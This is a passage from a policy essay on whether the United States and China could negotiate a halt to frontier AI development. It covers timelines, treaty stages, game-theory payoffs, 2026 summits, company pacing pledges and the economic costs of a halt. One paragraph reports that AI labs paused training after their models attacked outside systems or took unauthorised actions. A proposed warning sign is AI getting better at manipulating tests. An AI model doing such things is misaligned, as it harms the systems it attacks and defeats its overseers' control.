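In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what this implies for Anthropic's researchers. Computing did not grow faster, so methods must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and chips for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest improvements have already been found. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

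In another extrapolation, the writer Benjamin Todd projects that Anthropic's research will be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

### The case for longer timelines

There are good reasons to doubt these dates. METR's main measurement, a speed-up of 1.9 times, comes from an index of benchmark scores. Other ways of analysing the data give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in capability and no lasting change of pace. The internal models are evidence against this, but outsiders can't examine them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted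 most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Most benchmark tasks also have clear answers, and METR is uncertain how well the results apply to messier work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

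The uplift forecast is sensitive to its inputs. Kokotajlo's uplift estimate of 2 draws partly on a survey in which Anthropic employees reported a fourfold speed-up. A METR study measured only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this range is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With an uplift of 1.2 today and a doubling time of ten months, the same formula gives early 2032.

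Forecasters have also changed their minds repeatedly, so a treaty planned around a single date would have needed rescheduling twice in a year. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had postponed their forecasts for autonomous coding to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034. A few months later, *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

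An AI that replaces programmers is also not yet ASI, and Cotra acknowledges that as easy discoveries run out, AI has to help researchers more and more just to maintain the same pace. Automated AI research by 2028 seems a serious possibility, and ASI by then seems less likely. An ordinary treaty might be ready in time if the sceptics are right, but the shorter forecasts would leave time only for the quick routes.

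### MIRI's six stages and 120 days

Scher and colleagues describe how governments could proceed in six stages, as a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips and researching verification.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other before major training runs.
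3. They negotiate the limits on training, chips and research, and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on making ASI safe and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. The world builds ASI with safeguards.

None of the stages has a date. The first two would be useful even without a halt, because inspectors would know more about where the chips are. But the limits on training apply only from the fourth stage, so AI development would continue during the first three. Governments that expected automated research in 2028 could not go through the stages one after another and would have to start negotiating immediately.

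The draft's 120-day deadline for moving chips into declared sites assumes extensive preparation before the agreement enters into force. Officials would already be tracking clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, preparing buildings for relocated chips, and training staff. On the first day, teams would go to the largest data centres to stop anyone removing chips.

For comparison, the INF treaty gave inspectors 90 days to visit declared missile sites, whose locations both governments had already exchanged. A deadline of 120 days looks reasonable for large data centres but is probably too short for smaller owners, whose chips may need space in data centres that don't exist yet. Scher and colleagues suggest, as an alternative, deadlines of 10 days for the very largest sites and another 30 for those above 10,000 chips, but warn that staggered deadlines would give states more chances to hide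 chips.

### A calendar from decision to halt

The calendar below starts when the American and Chinese leaders decide they want a halt and tell their officials to arrange one. It allows nine months to negotiate the text, as long as the INF treaty took after Gorbachev's concession, and six months for approval, roughly what that treaty needed with a supportive Senate.

| Step | Months after the decision | Can it run in parallel? | Does it set the pace? |
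|---|---|---|---|
| Announce a freeze on the largest training runs | 0–1 | Yes | No |
| Negotiate the limits and inspection rules | 0–9 | Yes, with preparation | Yes |
| Map chips, train inspectors and prepare sites | 0–15 | Yes | Only if it runs late |
| Obtain a Security Council resolution for other states | 9–12 | Yes, with approval | No |
| Approve the agreement and pass domestic laws | 9–15 | Partly; drafting can start earlier | Yes |
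| Declare and consolidate clusters of more than 100 chips | 15–19 | No; it needs legal force | Yes |
| Find clusters of 16 to 100 chips | 15–39 | Yes, with routine monitoring | Only for full coverage |
| Develop and fit less intrusive monitoring devices | 0–36 at best, 0–84 at worst | Yes | No, if inspectors can work on site |

A working halt at all but the smallest clusters would therefore take 9 + 6 + 4 = 19 months. If the leaders decided in January 2027, the halt would be in place in August 2028, three months after the date Kokotajlo's simple extrapolation gives for the Automated Coder. Provisional application from the day of signature would remove the six-month wait and bring the halt forward to February 2028. If the leaders decided only after a disaster in January 2028, the halt would be in place in August 2029, or in February 2029 with provisional application.

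Negotiating the inspection rules is the longest step on this path and the hardest to predict. The nine-month estimate is optimistic because the INF negotiators had already argued about missiles for years. If negotiating the text took as long as it did for the NPT, the whole process would take 45 months and end in October 2030. Negotiators could save time by covering only the largest sites at first and adding smaller ones later.

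The early freeze matters most if advanced AI is close, and it would also be the hardest part to check. But governments can admit inspectors without a treaty. In May 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to monitor nuclear test sites in both countries, and by July American scientists were recording earth tremors near the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. Inspectors could likewise enter the largest AI data centres by invitation within weeks of a decision, while lawyers drafted the treaty.

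## Whether the United States, China and other governments would agree

Even the fastest route to a halt would begin only once the American and Chinese leaders decided they wanted one, and by early December 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had not done so. They met three times that year and agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they set no limits on chips, training or research. Whether they would ever agree to such limits depends largely on what each government expects to happen if both countries keep developing AI.

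### How fear of ASI changes the game

Suppose each government can either halt AI development or race towards ASI, and suppose for now that racing is safe. The payoffs below are invented, and the American payoff comes first in each pair.

| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States halts | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by racing than by halting, whatever China does. It scores 5 instead of 3 if China halts, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both countries race and score 1 each, though they would have scored 3 each if both had halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to halt is worth little because each side would gain by breaking it.

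Now suppose that if anyone races, there is a probability p of a disaster that costs both countries 20. The expected payoff from racing alone becomes

5(1 − p) − 20p = 5 − 25p,

which is less than the 3 from a joint halt once p is above 8 per cent. If p is 20 per cent, the table looks like this:

| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States halts | 3, 3 | −4, 0 |
| United States races | 0, −4 | −3.2, −3.2 |

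This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who must cooperate to catch a stag but may each leave to chase a hare. If China halts, the United States now does best to halt too. If China races, the United States still races, because it faces the danger either way and would also fall behind if it halted. Each government's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the other. At a 20 per cent risk, halting is the better choice if a government sees at least a 21 per cent chance that its rival will also halt. At a 10 per cent risk, that chance must be at least 64 per cent.

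ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) cites an Anthropic safety researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at 10 per cent. With these payoffs, a president who believed that figure would want a joint halt but would first ask for a lot of reassurance.

The United States and China would agree to a halt only if both thought the risk from AI was high enough. If the United States puts the risk at 5 per cent, racing alone has a payoff of 3.75 for it, so it races. China then races too, even if it puts the risk at 20 per cent.

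The model assumes that a second country joining the race adds no danger, which is probably wrong because competitors cut corners on safety. If a second country raised the risk from 20 to 24 per cent, each government would be slightly better off halting even if the other kept racing. The case for halting unilaterally depends on differences this small, which nobody can measure.

### When it pays to keep the agreement

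A government that has agreed to halt can still cheat. Let G be its expected gain from a secret lead that nobody discovers in time, L its loss if the others catch it, and d the chance that they do. It does better to comply if

d × L > (1 − d) × G, or d > G ÷ (G + L).

Coe and Vaynman's condition, described earlier, covers a secret effort that continues year after year, while this simpler one covers a single decision and shows how harsher punishment can make up for weaker inspections. If a secret lead is worth 40 units and the penalty for getting caught is 10, then d, the chance that the others both detect and punish a violation, has to be above 80 per cent. If the penalty is 40, d has to be above 50 per cent. If the others punish only half of the violations they find, d can't exceed 50 per cent, so even perfect detection gives a government facing the penalty of 40 no clear reason to comply.

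The chance of detection needed to deter cheating is lower if governments fear that a secret project could end in disaster. Suppose a disaster would leave the cheat 160 units worse off. At a 10 per cent risk of disaster, G falls from 40 to 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 160 = 20, and with a penalty of 10 the required chance of detection falls from 80 to 67 per cent. At a 20 per cent risk, G is zero, so a government gains nothing by cheating even if it is certain to go undetected.

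A detection rate of 80 per cent looks plausible for a secret project with 100,000 chips, but not for one with 5,000. An agreement that had to prevent projects that small would therefore need either heavy penalties or frightened governments.

### Three meetings in 2026

| Meeting | What the governments agreed about AI | How far this is from a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To hold a dialogue between the two governments | An agreement to talk, with no limits on the agenda |
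| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Part of the second of MIRI's six stages, without its advance notice of large training runs |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in major military decisions, according to the American side | A rule about how armies use AI, which leaves development alone |

In May, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry said that the Chinese and American leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo wanted the two countries to promote AI and to govern it better.

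Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, had made the subject more urgent. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains that Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restrictions, but then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools from China and leave its telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real reason to support rules on misuse and crisis communication. But because the fear is of American AI, Beijing could also respond by building its own.

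U.S. and Chinese officials discussed AI again just before Xi's visit to Washington in September. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi told his hosts that AI development must always remain under human control.

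The summit produced a channel for reporting incidents and the Super Intelligence Dialogue, for exchanging views on risks and benefits. The name can mislead because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese announcement calls it the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are otherwise nearly identical.

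The United States and China agreed to set up an AI safety channel and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

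On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would help a later treaty, because inspectors need to agree on what makes a model dangerous.

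Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip export rules. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should be involved in every major military decision that uses AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the agreement. It reports that Xi asked for more coordination against AI's safety risks and again spoke of human control.

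Xi and President Biden set a precedent for the Shenzhen understanding in November 2024, when they agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). The Shenzhen understanding covers far more military activity, but it would be very hard to check because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer chose a target or merely approved a machine's choice.

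Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade will probably take up much of that meeting, because the truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027. The consultant George Chen suggests in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that both sides may prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm goods.

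### Which game the two governments are playing

Trump talks as if the first table were right. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland in September. In Shenzhen he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements, and that the United States would not allow anyone to stifle it. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he opposed "robust regulation", while Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". If Anadolu's wording is right, Trump was rejecting more or less what a treaty would be.

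These remarks may describe something worse for a treaty than a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both leaders expect AI to bring so much growth and so many new medicines that if both countries race, the outcome is worth 4 to each instead of 1. Both then prefer this to a joint halt, which is worth 3 to each. Game theorists call this deadlock. Inspectors can't solve it, because neither side wants the deal even if both would keep it.

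Xi's position is less clear, because his promise to keep AI under human control could justify a halt, a testing regime or no change at all. He also told the same audience in Shenzhen that AI and the digital economy were engines of growth, and urged other countries to use AI to upgrade their industries. China has turned away American chips to build its own, and Lee notes that Beijing sees AI agents as a chance to overtake its rivals. None of this suggests that the Chinese government expects the AI race to kill its people.

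In 2026, both governments raced to develop AI but appeared worried about accidents. Each wants to know quickly if something goes wrong in the other's laboratories, and neither has publicly asked the other to stop. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, expected roughly this before the September summit, judging a sweeping slowdown unlikely and narrower cooperation possible. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement of any kind. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both have declared how much AI matters to them in global competition.

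But beliefs can change faster than interests usually do. Mythos seems to have changed minds in Beijing within weeks. Trump went from wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" to wanting "minimum guardrails" in eight weeks, a small move towards restraint. His term ends in January 2029, so a different president will be in office for more than half of the near term.

### A freeze that leaves China second

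The United States has more AI chips than China and better models, so a halt today would leave it ahead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib expect Beijing to refuse any deal that would make that lead permanent.

Suppose, in the first model, that a joint halt is worth only 1 to China instead of 3 because it locks in the American lead. China would then prefer racing alone to a joint halt until 5 − 25p fell to 1, which happens at a risk of 16 per cent. That is twice the earlier threshold of 8 per cent.

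The Soviet Union was behind the United States in nuclear weapons when it rejected the Baruch Plan, which suggests that a country trailing in AI may also reject a treaty. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reports a similar attitude among Communist Party advisers its columnist met in Beijing. When the columnist brought up American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear weapons, a Chinese counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

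However, a country that is behind and expects to fall further behind gains something from a freeze, because the freeze also stops the leader. If Chinese officials believed that American companies were a year or two from ASI, they would have good reason to want a halt before those companies got there. Washington would have good reason to refuse one, because it would expect to reach ASI first. Bessent expressed the American view after Shenzhen, when he described his country's technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

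An agreement could make second place in AI more acceptable to China. The United States could share AI medicines and software, let China buy enough monitored chips to run existing models, or accept limits that allow China to catch up before both countries stop. The MIRI draft includes two inducements, supervised chips and an equal veto. The veto may appeal more to China, which has already turned down American chips.

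### Threatening to throttle China's progress

Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal on the pace of AI that binds both countries. Computing power is the obvious target, because American export rules already cover chips, rented computing and chipmaking tools.

In the first table, a threat works by making the race worse for China. If throttling cut China's payoff from racing by more than 2 units, China would do better to halt, whatever the United States did. If the halt left China second, the cut would have to be more than 4 units. Washington can therefore get the same deal with a smaller threat if it offers China better terms.

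Estimates in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* suggest that the threat would be serious for a while. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including rented and smuggled chips.

| American policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if China's chip industry does badly | In 2030, if it does well |
|---|---|---|---|
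| Let Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls on sales, rental and smuggling | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls would roughly double the American advantage in 2027. By 2030 their effect would depend mostly on how many chips China could make itself, so the United States would have the most leverage in the next year or two.

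The clearest weakness of the proposal is that Beijing can retaliate. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* argues that China has become less dependent on the American market and has shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets. In DigiChina's forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society argues that "escalate to de-escalate" causes collateral damage without creating stable leverage. If the dispute spread to trade in general, it would also be expensive. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade.

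A threat also has to be conditional. If China expects Washington to tighten its controls whatever happens, it gains nothing by agreeing to pace its AI. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators expected this before the September summit, and the November chip rules, which came with no offer to lift them in return for restraint, proved them right. Rhodium Group describes the reasoning behind such policies as the view that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. That is a reason to keep the controls, whereas Goldstein and Salib's bargain would require Washington to be willing to give some of them up.

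Slowing China's AI development does not reduce the United States' own incentive to race. China would need a way to punish the United States for breaking a deal, and it might be able to do so by restricting rare earth exports. The threat of serious damage to each other's industries could keep both countries in compliance, but only if they stopped using such measures in their other disputes.

### A pact that needs no trust

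Wagman (2026) says in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two governments share an interest in avoiding catastrophe, since neither gains from AI that copies itself, escapes oversight or helps someone make a biological weapon. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks governments should agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown or pause in specified kinds of AI development. Wagman thinks it would be a mistake to negotiate how fast AI should move.

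Several of the proposed signs concern the models, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or getting better at manipulating tests. Others concern the developers, such as an unusual jump in chip use or a practice that makes it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences bad enough, that complying is rational. This is the condition written in symbols above.

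The plan has an advantage over an immediate halt because its restrictions take effect only if the danger gets closer. A president who thinks the danger is remote can therefore sign it while apparently giving up little, and the two governments would not have to agree today on how large p is.

The governments would still have to agree later on whether a warning sign had appeared. That could be hard for a sign such as AI's growing role in AI research, because the strongest evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic is confidential. Chinese officials would see only the published part, and American officials would know even less about a laboratory in Hangzhou. Outsiders could more easily detect an unusual jump in chip use, but that may be the least informative sign if progress comes mostly from better methods.

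The warning signs would also probably appear in American laboratories first. If only the company that triggers a brake has to stop, Chinese developers can continue until they reach the same point, and the United States loses its lead. If everyone has to stop, China again stays in second place. Negotiators could perhaps accept one of these outcomes, but they would face the choice even if the treaty set no speed limits.

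The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, also argued before the September talks that a deal requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. It warned that important groups might not work on pacing until one of the governments treated it as at least possible. That seems the more immediate obstacle, since neither government has proposed even Wagman's pact, which would be easier to negotiate than a halt.

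### The United Nations and the G20

On 23 September 2026, the day before Xi arrived at the White House, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. The briefing created no binding obligations, and the council can do little more until the United States and China agree.

Other UN bodies have less power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is not allowed to cover military AI or tell governments what to do. It could still help with a halt by giving governments an account of the danger that no government wrote, as climate scientists did for emissions targets. That takes years. The Trump administration also told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

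China is much friendlier to international bodies. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and a year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. But these efforts are mainly meant to spread AI, and a body whose members joined to get more of it would be poorly suited to negotiating a ban.

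Britain has the most ambitious current proposal. On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

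The announcement does not propose a cap on training or chips. Independent checks would be a larger step than anything Trump and Xi have agreed to, because outsiders would need access to the laboratories. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that he would object to them. The United States and China both belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could weaken the text or refuse to sign it. Xi could sign a declaration on human control without changing any policy.

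### The countries that make chips and tools

A production halt would also need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. None of their governments is known to support a halt, and all four have reasons to be wary of one.

Taiwan has the most to lose from a halt in chip production. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argues in DigiChina that Taiwan's importance to the chip industry is its best defence against political marginalisation. A halt would weaken that defence, and the United States and China would negotiate it without Taiwan. Feifei Hung, another contributor, already worries that the Trump administration treats Taiwan's security as something to bargain with. At the Shenzhen meeting, where Xi asked for coordination on AI safety, Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to Xinhua.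 Officials in Taipei could reasonably suspect that any AI deal between the two countries would be accompanied by one about Taiwan.

South Korea wants to become one of the world's three leading AI powers, and in October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply it with more than 260,000 GPUs. To join such a treaty, its government would have to give up that plan and most of the country's income from high-bandwidth memory.

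The Netherlands and Japan have followed American restrictions on chipmaking tools since 2023, so they are used to giving up some sales at Washington's request. The Dutch have also learned that China may retaliate if they act against it. In autumn 2025 their government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. Beijing blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, carmakers began to run short of simple chips, and in November the Dutch suspended the order that had given them control.

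If Washington and Beijing jointly asked for a halt, these four governments would probably go along. They depend on the United States for their defence, and neither power would buy what the halt banned. They would want compensation, as poorer countries did under the Montreal Protocol, and Taiwan would want security guarantees that Beijing would strongly object to. But none of them is likely to start a halt alone, because it would bear all the losses and a rival could take its customers.

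## Companies, investors and voters

An American president who wanted a halt would need support in Congress and would face resistance from some of the country's most valuable companies. In 2026 the leading AI companies asked for a slower pace and for the means to stop in an emergency, but none asked for a ban. Most Americans also want AI to slow down, though it is unclear how many base their vote on it. Investors may be a bigger obstacle, because much of the stock market now depends on AI continuing to grow.

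### What the companies asked for

On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a way to pause development worldwide. Its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute, wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Quartz (2026) reports. They did not propose starting a pause. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, they wanted companies to be able to verify that their rivals had stopped, so that nobody could use a pause to get ahead in secret. OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace.

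In the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, published on 28 July, employees of the leading companies asked only that Washington back international work on the tools and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. A few wanted more than tools. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," according to Axios.

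Both companies also paused some of their own training that summer, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several, after their models attacked outside systems or took other unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but said the industry needed slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.

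On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for an immediate slowdown in three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic promised to do this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need government help, because some of this coordination raises legal problems.
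3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry had to slow down and promised to let evaluators in too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

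None of this was support for a ban. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and hoped it would gain an extra year or two for safety research. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three agreements he thought world leaders might reach. The easiest would forbid narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, and a harder one would require tests before release. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself, but still let development continue.

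The White House responded with a voluntary accord. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

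Anthropic went further two months later. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive also proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of AI self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development. But he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

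### Self-interest and the charge of racing

Critics on the political right think the companies want rules that hurt their competitors. Sacks has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", which the company denies. Anthropic made its June appeal about a week after filing confidentially for a stock-market listing (Fortune, 2026). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's September essay was a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. In August Sacks mocked the company's plans as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

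It is reasonable to suspect that leading AI companies support regulation to hold back competitors. Audits cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and slower AI development makes it harder for anyone to overtake the leaders. Anthropic also wants the US government to stop sales of advanced chips to China, which would hold back its Chinese rivals. But regulatory capture is a poor explanation for anyone's support for a full halt. A training limit of 10^24 FLOP would prevent Anthropic from making the future models that its investors are paying for.

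Critics who want a halt complain that the companies ask for a slowdown while they keep speeding up their own work. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic competes at the frontier and its good practices spread to rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this also draws rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that Anthropic could spread good practices from second place.

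One of Anthropic's promises is easy to measure. For 14 days after training a new leading model, the company will not use it for research on improving later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving beside a precipice in fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models would lead to a dangerous one. The rule would then add at most

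6 × 14 = 84 days.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts it at 60 to 90 days. Over six generations that adds up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. It is also almost as long as the 19 months governments might need to arrange a halt after deciding on one, so a legal waiting period could help even people who want a treaty. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers and older models could keep working during each wait.

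The companies reply that none of them can safely slow down much alone. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a six-week delay is a real sacrifice. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who want governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. A company can consistently want a rule for everyone while refusing to follow it alone, just as people can support higher taxes without donating to the treasury. A better test of sincerity is whether a company supports laws that would bind it. Anthropic has backed such laws in three states and now proposes a stricter federal one that would still let it build more powerful models.

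### What a halt would cost

A halt to chip production would end most of the $670 billion in spending on computing clusters by the largest American technology companies this year. American output would fall by less at first, because much of the money buys imported chips and servers. But builders, electricians and equipment makers would lose work quickly.

Shareholders would lose money as soon as they believed a halt was coming. According to Axios, about 40 per cent of the stock market depends on the story investors tell about AI, and shares account for a record one-third of American wealth. If the AI-related shares lost half their value, an invented but plausible figure, and no others moved, the market would fall by

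0.40 × 0.50 = 20 per cent,

and Americans' total wealth by about 7 per cent. The American market fell by about half between 2000 and 2002, and the recession that accompanied it was mild. A president could survive a fall of 20 per cent, but would have to explain to people with retirement savings why the government had chosen to cause it.

Different kinds of halt would hurt different companies.

| | If chip production stops | If only large training runs stop |
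|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Loses most of its sales | Keeps selling chips for inference, though probably fewer |
| Cloud companies | Can't expand, but can charge more for the chips they own | Lose customers that train large models |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Can keep training on existing chips | Can sell today's models but can't build much better ones |
| Businesses that use AI | Pay more as demand outgrows supply | Keep today's tools without major upgrades |

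Nvidia's revenue exceeded $200 billion in the year to January 2026, and about nine-tenths of it came from data centres. A production halt would therefore destroy most of the business of one of the world's most valuable companies. A training limit would be worse for the AI developers. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, the largest initial offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors bought the shares even though Anthropic had warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus, which also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

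Investors have tolerated small delays so far. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the six-week postponement, after dipping below their $83 offer price the week before. One day's trading is weak evidence, and the announcement may have reassured people who feared an accident or harsher regulation. But the rise suggests that a company can slow down a little without its shareholders revolting. A halt that might last decades would be very different, because it would remove the growth investors paid for.

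Abroad, Taiwan and South Korea would suffer most. TSMC's revenue of about $122 billion in 2025 equalled roughly a seventh of Taiwan's GDP, although less than a fifth of that revenue came from AI processors. If a treaty defined AI chips narrowly, TSMC could keep making phone and computer processors and would lose much less than Nvidia. South Korea earned about a quarter of its export income from chips in 2025. High-bandwidth memory was only part of that, but the fastest-growing part, and SK Hynix depends on it far more than Samsung does.

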